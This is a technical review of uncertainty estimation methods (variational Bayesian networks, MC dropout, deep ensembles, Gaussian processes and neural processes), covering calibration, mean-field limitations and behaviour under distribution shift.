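# Neural processes compared with Bayesian neural networks and MC dropout: calibrated prediction under distribution shift

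## Predictive uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift

A neural network normally returns a single number or class name for each input. Predictive uncertainty estimation attaches probabilities to these answers, so that a doctor, an engineer or another program can treat a firm prediction differently from a guess. Methods differ mostly in how they obtain the probabilities. Variational Bayesian networks and MC dropout make the network random, while neural processes learn from many small datasets how much a few observations narrow down the remaining values. The hard test for all of these methods is making predictions when the inputs, or the whole problem, differ from the training data.

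### A curve with a gap in the data

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a small regression problem that shows where predictive uncertainty should grow. The data are observations of a sine wave at inputs in two separate clusters, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. Near the clusters, the data constrain the curve tightly, so a good predictor should give error bars not much wider than the noise. Beyond the outer edges of the clusters, the curve could continue in many ways, so the error bars should widen. They should also widen in the gap, because curves that agree at both clusters can still differ between them, though for a smooth curve the data on either side limit how much.

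That last demand depends on what one assumes about the curve. Someone who knows that it is a straight line can predict confidently in the gap, because two clusters of data determine a line most precisely between them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) notes that under exact Bayesian inference for a linear model, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between two points it cannot exceed the larger of its values at those points. A narrow error bar in the gap is a mistake when the model is flexible enough to fit many different curves through the same data and the error bar does not reflect them.

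The sine-wave experiment separates the effect of the model from the effect of the approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior. With a network of one hidden layer and 50 units, HMC gave error bars that widened in the gap between the data. Mean-field variational inference, the usual fast approximation, gave error bars about as narrow in the gap as at the data.

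### The predictive distribution and what makes it wide

The predictive distribution is the probabilities a model assigns to the possible outputs for a given input. It is a bell curve over the output at each input in the sine problem, and a list of class probabilities for a classifier.

Two things widen it. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric, is noise or class overlap that remains even for someone who knows the function. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic, is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data can reduce it. For regression the two add up. If $f$ stands for a candidate function and $\sigma_f^2(x)$ for the noise variance that goes with it, then the variance of an output $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, given the data $D$, is

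$$\mathrm{Var}[y_* \mid x_*, D] = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\sigma_f^2(x_*)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_f\big[f(x_*)\big].$$

The first term is data uncertainty, which stays near 0.01 everywhere in the sine problem. The second is model uncertainty, which is small at the clusters and large away from them.

In classification, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes model uncertainty as low when sampled models agree and higher as they spread out, while data uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the labels themselves. A classifier might give "cat" a probability of one half because the photograph is blurred and every plausible model gives one half. It might also do so because the training set held few animals of this sort, and half of the models give nearly one while the other half give nearly zero. The predictive distribution is the same in both cases, but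 more training data would help only in the second.

Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) stress in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that calibration is separate from accuracy. A network that is right 95% of the time but states 99.9% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. Forecasts can also be well calibrated but nearly useless, as when a forecaster gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

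Calibration also depends on the data distribution, so a model that is well calibrated on one distribution may not be on another. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) trained six methods on artificial two-dimensional points from two overlapping classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful. Far outside that region, the neural methods, including MC dropout and an ensemble, mostly gave class probabilities close to one with almost no spread, while a Gaussian process stayed near one half. This is partly because a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, becomes a linear function far enough from the data. The final step that turns scores into probabilities then drives them to zero or one. On one of the two main datasets, the extreme probabilities almost matched the true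 ones in the outer part of the test data, but only by luck, since almost no training points lay there. The study covers only three artificial datasets, so it is evidence that good calibration can coexist with unfounded certainty, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Matching observed frequencies can also conflict with being cautious. After a single observation, of class 1, the raw frequency estimate for class 1 is 100%, with zero variance. A uniform prior over the unknown probability gives $(s+1)/(N+2)$ after $s$ cases of class 1 in $N$ observations, here two thirds. This second estimate is statistically biased but more sensible to act on. The difference disappears with plenty of data, but in the gap in the data or beyond its edge, the prior largely determines the prediction.

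### Bayes' rule for an unknown function

Bayesian inference makes the role of the prior explicit. A prior $p(f)$ spreads probability over functions before any data arrive, and the likelihood $p(D \mid f)$ measures how well a function accounts for the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, and averaging over the posterior gives the predictive distribution:

$$p(f \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid f)\,p(f)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, f)\,p(f \mid D)\,df.$$

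In a neural network the weights $\theta$ determine the function, so $\theta$ takes the place of $f$. The denominator, $p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$, is hard to compute because it adds up the fit of every possible setting of the weights. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this integral has an exact formula, derived in *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes. No such formula exists for a network, whose output depends nonlinearly on its weights. Trying every combination of weights is also impractical, since the small sine-wave network has 151 weights and biases, and testing ten values of each would take $10^{151}$ evaluations. HMC works for networks of that size, but Foong, Burt and colleagues had trouble making it converge beyond two hidden layers.

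Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$, for instance an independent bell curve for each weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when two distributions coincide. Writing it out and inserting Bayes' rule gives

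$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\theta) - \log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)\big] + \log p(D),$$

and moving terms across,

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the bracketed part never exceeds $\log p(D)$, the "evidence", and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO shrinks the distance to the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO does not contain the difficult integral. It is a term that rewards fitting the data minus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and ordinary gradient methods can handle both. To make a prediction, one draws $M$ weight settings from $q$ and averages their predictive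 distributions.

This does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. The family $q$ may be too simple, as in the gap, or the prior may be poor. Foong, Burt and colleagues point out that a standard normal prior on every weight, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, implies outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before any data are seen, which is far too large for normalised data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates under shift when the model is wrong.

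### The Gaussian process and the deep ensemble

A Gaussian process (GP) is the case where the Bayesian calculation works exactly, which makes it the usual reference. It puts a prior directly on functions, such that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ fixes how strongly the values at two inputs go together; a common one, $\exp(-\tfrac12|x-x'|^2)$, is near one for close neighbours and near zero for distant points. With a prior mean of zero, noise variance $\sigma^2$, kernel matrix $K$ among the training inputs and kernel values $\mathbf{k}_*$ between them and the new input, the posterior for the function at $x_*$ has

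$$\text{mean } \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance } k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The variance of a Gaussian process (GP) starts at its prior value, and data can only reduce it. With one observation and noise of 0.1, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.01 at the observed input, but only to 0.64 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (Butler, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same return to the prior when a GP extrapolates household electricity use past the end of its data.

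The GP's good behaviour comes from its kernel, and a different kernel can undo it. A periodic kernel keeps the GP confident far from the data, whether or not that confidence is justified. In a further experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues, with two statistically identical classes, tuning the kernel to the data pushed the GP's uncertainty towards zero everywhere. Exact GP inference is also slow on large datasets, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of data points. The GP is still useful, both in its own right and as a reference for Bayesian networks, because a Bayesian network with suitably scaled priors approaches a GP as its layers grow wider. Foong, Burt and colleagues used this limit as a stand-in for exact inference in the network.

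A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, without attempting to approximate a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks, each with one output for the mean and another for the noise variance, trained on the full dataset to give high probability to the observed outputs. They also suggested adding slightly perturbed training inputs as an option. For regression, the combined variance is the average of the five noise variances plus the variance of the five means, the same two-part sum as above. If five networks in the gap predict 0.2, 0.6, −0.4, 0.9 and −0.3, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is about 0.51, nearly all of it from disagreement between the networks.

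It is less clear why disagreement among networks should measure model uncertainty. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that an ensemble does not converge to the true posterior however many members it has, though it often beats variational inference in practice. With a convex loss, such as log loss, the averaged prediction never does worse than its members do on average. But *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that, for simplified networks with random features and only the last layer trained, the ensemble's spread measures how far a model of this size differs from an infinitely wide one. The spread then reflects sensitivity to capacity, which more data need not remove. It is an open question how far the proof applies to ordinary networks. On regression datasets with artificial gaps, the ensemble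 in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) was one of only two methods with clearly more model uncertainty inside the gap on five datasets out of six. The empirical results so far are a reason to include ensembles in every comparison, despite the theoretical doubts.

### Three methods and three kinds of shift

A variational Bayesian network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution fitted by maximising the ELBO. Each draw of the weights gives a prediction, and the average over several draws is the predictive distribution.

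Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network. MC dropout also applies it at test time and uses the spread of repeated predictions for the same input to estimate uncertainty.

A neural process is a network trained on many tasks. Given the labelled points of a new task, called the context set, it produces a predictive distribution at the inputs of a target set. Some versions also sample a global latent variable, shared by all predictions in a task, to represent the task's underlying function.

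Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and researchers apply the term to at least three situations.

Covariate shift, which sounds like the mildest kind, changes where the inputs come from but not the task or the relation between input and output. This happens when a hospital's model receives patients of a different age. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) tests image classifiers on another example, 22 corrupted versions of a standard image collection. Single-task methods rely on model uncertainty rising at such inputs. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) points out that in a classical Bayesian neural network, a new test input does not change the posterior over the weights. The fitted functions must therefore already disagree at that input for uncertainty to rise. Distance from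 the training data is also not always a good guide to how uncertain a model should be. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes does well on extreme cases it never saw, while one trained only on extreme cases does poorly near the boundary.

Neural processes were designed for new tasks from a familiar task family, which is the collection of related datasets that supplies the training tasks, such as thousands of noisy sine waves with different heights and phases. Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, illustrate the idea with functions drawn from a GP with a fixed kernel, where each function supplies one dataset. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) makes the assumption precise by treating tasks as independent draws from one random process. The best possible prediction is then the posterior of that process given the context set,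 so the prior comes from the training tasks. Jha, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Process Family*, give the difficulty of choosing priors over weights as one reason for this approach. Learning the prior from tasks also changes the correct prediction in the gap between the two clusters. A neural process trained well on sine waves could infer height and phase from the clusters and give a narrow error bar between them, which would be correct if the new function were also a sine wave.

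The same narrow error bar would be wrong for a sawtooth curve, and a task from an unfamiliar family presents the same problem. In a simple case from *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration From Human-Interpretable Representations* (2024), one parameter of the functions averages 2 in the training tasks and 3 in the test tasks, and a plain neural process gets worse as the parameter leaves the training range. The context set was empty, so the model had no observations with which to correct its learned expectation. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) studied related networks that predict sequences and found that the ones that best fitted their training source seemed the least robust to a change of source.

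It can be hard to tell where the family of tasks a model can handle ends. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) studied a simplified transformer that, like a neural process, predicts from examples supplied with the query. The model handled new linear functions well, but not a general change in the input distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that success on tasks outside the training distribution depended on the diversity of the training tasks, and that transformers failed on linear functions whose coefficient vectors were orthogonal to all those in training.

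| Kind of shift | Variational Bayesian network, MC dropout, deep ensemble | Neural process |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, same task | Designed for one task; uncertainty should rise, without a guarantee | Covered only if the training tasks included similar changes |
| New task, familiar family | Needs training on the new task's data | Designed for this: needs only a context set |
| New task, unfamiliar family | Needs training on the new task's data | Outside the design |

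The lower two rows are the same for the single-task methods because these methods are not trained on a family of tasks, so a new task cannot fall outside one. However, they need enough data from each new task to train on. A neural process can also encounter two kinds of shift at once, when an unfamiliar function comes with target inputs outside the range it was trained on. A poor score alone does not show which shift caused it.

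## Fitting a Bayesian neural network by variational inference

Fitting a neural network with the ELBO requires several further choices, which can matter as much as the formula itself. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) put together Bayes by Backprop, the procedure that most later work uses or modifies.

### From a prior to a prediction

The prior on each weight is usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. In mean-field variational inference, the approximate posterior $q$ is also a product of independent Gaussians, but each weight $\theta_j$ has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which training adjusts. Because the weights are independent under $q$, it can represent how tightly the data constrain each weight but not correlations between weights.

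Using two numbers per weight doubles the number of trainable parameters. The small sine-wave network has 151 weights and biases, so it needs 302 parameters. The largest network that Blundell and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had 2.4 million weights and needed 4.8 million parameters.

Training has to find out how a change in $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ alters an average over random weights. The reparameterisation trick turns this into ordinary backpropagation by drawing the randomness first and then computing the weight from it:

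$$\epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \theta_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \sigma_j = \log(1 + e^{\rho_j}).$$

The last formula keeps $\sigma_j$ positive for any $\rho_j$, so the optimiser can move $\rho_j$ freely. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the data loss with respect to the weight, the loss has gradient $g_j$ with respect to the mean and $g_j\epsilon_j$ with respect to the standard deviation. When the loss rises on both sides of the mean, $g_j$ and $\epsilon_j$ tend to have the same sign, so gradient descent shrinks $\sigma_j$. When a weight has no effect on the training predictions, $g_j$ is zero, so only the prior affects the weight's mean and standard deviation.

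The loss is minus the ELBO. With Gaussian priors the KL term has an exact formula, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \left[\log\frac{s}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}{2s^2} - \frac12\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big].$$

For other priors, one can estimate the KL term from the sampled weights, which Blundell and colleagues found to work about as well. If the data are split into $B$ minibatches, each step uses the likelihood of its own minibatch and $1/B$ of the KL term, so a full pass counts the KL term once. Adding the whole KL term at every step, an easy programming mistake, makes the penalty $B$ times too strong. Blundell and colleagues preferred an uneven split with the same total, putting about half of the KL term on the first minibatch, a quarter on the second and so on.

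A prediction is then the average of the network's outputs over several draws of the weights from $q$. Running the network once with the weights set to their means $\mu_j$ takes less compute but loses the spread between draws.

### Choices that decide how wide the error bars are

**Prior variance.** A weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.9 to the KL term if the prior standard deviation $s$ is 1. It adds 12.5 if $s$ is 0.1, because its mean is then in the tail of the prior, and 4.1 if $s$ is 10, because its distribution is then much narrower than the prior. The fit to the data must improve by at least that amount to justify the weight. A wide layer sums many random weights, so Foong and colleagues divided the prior variance by the number of inputs to the layer to keep the functions at a sensible scale.

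The shape of the prior also affects accuracy. With a Gaussian prior, Blundell and colleagues' test error on MNIST rose from 1.82% to 2.04% as they widened the layers from 400 to 1,200 units. With a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, the error fell from 1.36% to 1.32% over the same range of widths, about the level of a network trained with dropout. They chose the mixture's settings on validation data. Adjusting the prior by gradient descent during training made the results worse, apparently because the few prior parameters adapted quickly to the poor initial weights and then kept the weights near those values.

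**Weight on the KL term.** Many implementations multiply the KL term by some $\beta$ below one. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ gives the ordinary loss for a model whose likelihood is $p(D \mid \theta)^{1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, every observation counts ten times. Suppose we estimate a single number with prior variance 1 from one observation with noise variance 1. The correct posterior variance is 1/2, but $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1/11. Researchers call such a posterior "cold", by analogy with temperature in physics. Some versions raise the prior to the same power as the likelihood, which also narrows a Gaussian prior.

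Cold posteriors often predict better than the correct ones, for reasons that remain disputed. But their model uncertainty no longer corresponds to the stated model and dataset. To judge a claim that a variational network is well calibrated, a reader needs to know $\beta$ and the data used to choose it.

**Initial variance.** If each weight's standard deviation $\sigma_j$ starts at 0.1, a unit that sums 100 inputs of size one receives noise with standard deviation 1. If each starts at 0.01, the noise has standard deviation 0.1. A large starting value can hide the signal in noise before the network has learned anything. With a small one, early training resembles that of an ordinary network, but after a short run the final $\sigma_j$ may still partly depend on its starting value.

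**Number of samples.** Blundell and colleagues tried between one and ten weight draws per training step, and one is often enough. Prediction usually needs more. If a class probability varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten draws has a standard error of about 0.09. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of averaging on an 11-million-parameter image classifier. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions, was 0.150 with the mean weights alone and 0.019 with 64 draws, while accuracy hardly changed (62.4% and 62.7%).

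### Why the error bars stay narrow in a gap

Foong and colleagues proved that a mean-field network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot fully avoid the narrow error bars of the sine-wave experiment, whatever the choice of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With a single input, take two points on opposite sides of zero and a third point $r$ closer to zero than either. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

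If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both outer points, it cannot exceed 0.14 at $r$. With more than one input dimension, the bound holds on lines through the origin and on lines that cross a plane $x_d = 0$ at right angles. The bound depends only on the independence of the weights, so a better optimiser or prior cannot remove it.

A small example shows how independence causes the problem. Suppose a network has three fixed hidden units, $\max(0, x+1)$, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$, with output weights $w$, $-2w$ and $w$, where $w$ is a standard normal variable. The output is a triangle of random height, with standard deviation 1 at $x = 0$ and zero at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. If the weights keep their variances (1, 4 and 1) but are independent, the output variance becomes 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 8 at $x = 1$. Making the function certain again at $x = 1$ requires shrinking the first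 two variances to zero, which also removes the uncertainty at $x = 0$. A mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, so their errors cannot cancel at the data points while leaving wide error bars in the gap between them.

In general, for fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Every term is convex in $x$, so the sum is too. MC dropout that leaves the inputs alone has fixed first-layer weights, so for one hidden layer its variance is always convex, as in a linear model, and cannot peak in a gap. If dropout also removes inputs, the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points surrounding it. In the Gaussian case, random first-layer weights add a second term, which is not convex but obeys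 restrictions that lead to the bound above.

Foong and colleagues showed that a second hidden layer removes the theoretical limit. A two-hidden-layer network, either mean-field or with dropout on its hidden units, can approximate any continuous mean and variance on a bounded region as closely as desired. In the Gaussian construction, one second-layer unit represents the mean, and another represents the desired standard deviation and feeds the output through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1. With dropout on the inputs, no depth is enough, because the variance cannot be small at both of two points where the mean predictions differ substantially.

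Training does not necessarily find these solutions. In the gap between two clusters of data, both methods were often overconfident by a factor of ten, compared with exact inference in the corresponding infinitely wide network. The networks tested had up to several hidden layers, and extra depth did not help. Foong and colleagues then started the optimisation from weights that already gave wide error bars in the gap. Maximising the ELBO narrowed them, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

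This can do practical harm when a program uses uncertainty to choose which data to collect. On a 14-dimensional ship-engine dataset, Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points and added 50 more, each time taking the point with the highest predictive variance. The Gaussian process had a test error of 0.04 with points chosen this way, compared with 0.12 with randomly chosen points. For a mean-field network with one hidden layer, choosing by variance raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, which is close to the error of always predicting the average. The network had skipped whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, the two ways of choosing points gave almost the same error (0.31 and 0.32).

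These results come from regression, and mean-field networks do better in some classification tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) compared a mean-field network with MC dropout and a ten-member ensemble on predicting protein binding and cell types. The mean-field network's uncertainty responded most consistently to unfamiliar data and class imbalance, but the network took longer to train and needed more tuning.

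### Wide networks that return to the prior

Mean-field inference can also fail at the data points themselves. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) studied regression networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which f(−x) = −f(x). They proved that, for a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the layers grow wider. The exact posterior instead converges to a Gaussian process that fits the data.

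Consider one hidden layer with $H$ units and standard normal priors, where the output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_i w_i\,\phi(a_i)$. Because the weights are independent under $q$, the mean prediction is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(a_i)]$. Under the prior both expectations are zero for an odd activation, so a useful prediction requires shifting the output weights and the hidden units together. Every shift adds to the KL term, which contains half the sum of the squared means. The total KL has a ceiling, since the prior itself is a permitted answer with a KL of zero, and the improvement in fit over the prior is limited however wide the network is. The shifts therefore stay bounded while the factor $1/\sqrt{H}$ goes to zero. For a single input, the mean prediction can differ from that of the prior by at most

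$$\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{H}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

With a KL of 10 and 10,000 hidden units, this is 0.094 at $x = 1$. In an experiment with two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, networks with more than about 1,000 units stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior's mean of zero.

The proof does not carry over to ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a positive average under the prior, so shifting every output weight by $1/\sqrt{H}$ produces a mean function that does not vanish, and adds only one half to the KL in total. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset that wide ReLU networks do fit. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse, though not always because they were approaching the prior. The guarantee is also weak for large datasets, because with one hidden layer the width has to grow faster than the square of the number of observations. Coker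 and colleagues suggest that cold posteriors may work partly because they undo this excessive pull towards the prior.

### A pixel that is always black

Better inference would fix the narrow gap and the return to the prior, but it can make predictions worse under covariate shift. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled network posteriors with HMC, a near-exact method, and compared the results with a maximum a posteriori (MAP) network. A MAP network uses only the most probable setting of the weights and corresponds to ordinary training with weight decay. The HMC network was over five percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images of everyday objects, but on heavily pixelated ones it got 44% right, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

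The cause is easiest to see with MNIST, where pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. Let $w$ be the weight from such a pixel to a hidden unit. The product of pixel and weight is always zero, so the likelihood depends only on the other weights $\theta'$, and with an independent prior the posterior splits into two factors:

$$p(w, \theta' \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\big]\; p(w).$$

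The weight $w$ keeps its prior distribution no matter how many images the network is trained on. MAP training sets $w$ to zero, where the density of a zero-mean Gaussian prior is highest.

Suppose that 100 border pixels brighten to 0.5 at test time, that their weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, and that the digit contributes 1 to the hidden unit. In the MAP network the unit still outputs 1. In the Bayesian network the border adds a random amount with standard deviation $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$ to the unit's input. Averaging over draws does not cancel this noise, because the ReLU removes negative values and keeps positive ones, so the average output rises to about 2.5. If the pixels become bright enough, each sampled network's predicted class may depend only on its random border weights.

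The Bayesian network loses accuracy because, under its prior, a pixel that never varied in training is no less important than one at the centre of the digit. Few people would hold that belief. One could defend the network's wide uncertainty as honest because nobody knows what a bright border pixel means, and the average does become less confident if the sampled networks disagree, but this defence depends on the same prior.

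The argument extends to any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, it covers combinations within small patches. Noise changes these combinations, while shifting an image leaves its patches largely unchanged. This matches which corruptions hurt the HMC networks most.

A mean-field posterior has the same problem with black pixels, since the loss for their weights contains only the KL term, which is smallest at the prior. It partly avoids the problem in other cases, such as when two neighbouring pixels are always equal. The data then fix the sum of their weights but not the difference. The exact posterior leaves the difference uncertain, but a mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, so it can keep the sum precise only by making both weights precise. This independence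 also narrows error bars in a gap, but here it protects accuracy. On MNIST digits with added noise, Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracies of 62.5% for mean-field inference, 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for MAP.

Cold posteriors helped against some kinds of noise but hurt under other corruptions, with no significant gain on average. A more targeted remedy is to give the first-layer weights a prior covariance of $\alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ is small. Weights along input directions that never vary in the training data are then close to zero under both the prior and the posterior. This prior made the HMC networks more accurate under most shifts, but they still did worse than MAP when the contrast changed.

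### Priors over functions

Another remedy is to state the prior in terms of functions, where it is easier to say what one believes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, kept random weights as a way of producing random functions but replaced the KL term over weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big).$$

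The prior $p(f)$ can be, for example, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel or a distribution over piecewise linear functions. The difficulty is computing the KL divergence between distributions over whole functions. Sun and colleagues proved that this divergence equals the largest KL divergence between the distributions of function values at any finite set of inputs, called a measurement set. The divergence can be infinite if the network cannot produce the kind of function the prior describes.

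In practice they fix the size of the measurement set. At each step, the set combines a minibatch of training inputs with random points from the region where predictions will be needed, and they estimate the gradient of the KL term from samples. They also tried choosing the points adversarially to maximise the divergence. This generalised poorly, probably because such points lie near the training data and so do not constrain the network to follow the prior elsewhere. The choice of sampling region therefore matters, because the network is not trained to match the prior where no measurement points fall.

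On 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$, the predictions of Bayes by Backprop changed drastically with network size, while those of the functional version stayed consistent for larger networks. A factorised Gaussian network with a single layer of 100 units still could not produce varied functions under the new objective. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, object that most functional priors are Gaussian processes, so the network ends up approximating a simpler model. They prefer to learn a weight prior from related datasets.

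### IVON and the return to larger networks

Bayes by Backprop has also been hard to scale. Shen and colleagues kept the factorised Gaussian but changed the optimiser. Their method, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per training example. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of examples $N$ gives the ordinary ELBO, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a cold posterior, with $\beta = N/\lambda$.

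IVON gets the variances from the curvature of the loss. At each step it draws weights $\theta$ around the mean $m$, computes the gradient $\hat g$ there and estimates the curvature as

$$\hat h = \hat g\,\frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the loss is a parabola, $\tfrac12 h(\theta - m)^2$, the gradient is $h(\theta - m)$, and the average of $\hat h$ is exactly $h$. IVON keeps a running average of these estimates, with a correction that keeps it positive, and uses it both to scale the step in $m$ and to set

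$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay. The estimate needs only the ordinary gradient, so a training step takes about as long as with Adam, the standard optimiser. The starting value of $h$ sets the initial variance. With $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and negligible weight decay, a value of 0.01 gives $\sigma = 0.045$ and a value of 1 gives 0.0045. Shen and colleagues found that too small a starting value can destabilise training and too large a one can hurt performance.

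A 773-million-parameter GPT-2 language model trained from scratch with IVON reached a slightly better validation score than one trained with AdamW, the usual version of Adam. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, a 26-million-parameter network reached 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.022 with IVON, against 75.2% and 0.066 with AdamW. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, IVON's ECE was 0.008, the same as for MC dropout, compared with 0.053 for Bayes by Backprop. A deep ensemble of five networks was more accurate than a single IVON network. An earlier version of IVON, with five networks combined, won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a near-exact posterior. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales activations using minibatch statistics.

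The earlier results still apply to IVON. Shen and colleagues show an example in which IVON's error bars widen between clusters, but the bound on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks holds for every factorised Gaussian, however it is fitted. The black pixel also remains a problem, because its weights have zero gradient, so $h$ decays towards zero and $\sigma$ rises to $1/\sqrt{\lambda\delta}$, the standard deviation of the prior.

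Since 2025 most of the new results have come from fine-tuning large models. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used IVON for LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, separately on each of six sets of commonsense questions. In the IVON runs, they also removed the 10% of trained weights with the largest variance. The other Bayesian methods in the comparison were a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around weights already trained, and BLoB, a variant of Bayes by Backprop. The table gives averages over the six sets, with ECE in percentage points. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the log probability given to the right answer, so lower is better.

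| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace approximation | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, 10 weight draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, 10 weight draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate but not the best calibrated, and none of these test questions came from a shifted distribution. The gain from sampling can also be small. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), averaging predictions from eight weight samples instead of using the mean weights improved the calibration scores slightly in one domain, while accuracy fell from 89.02% to 88.93%.

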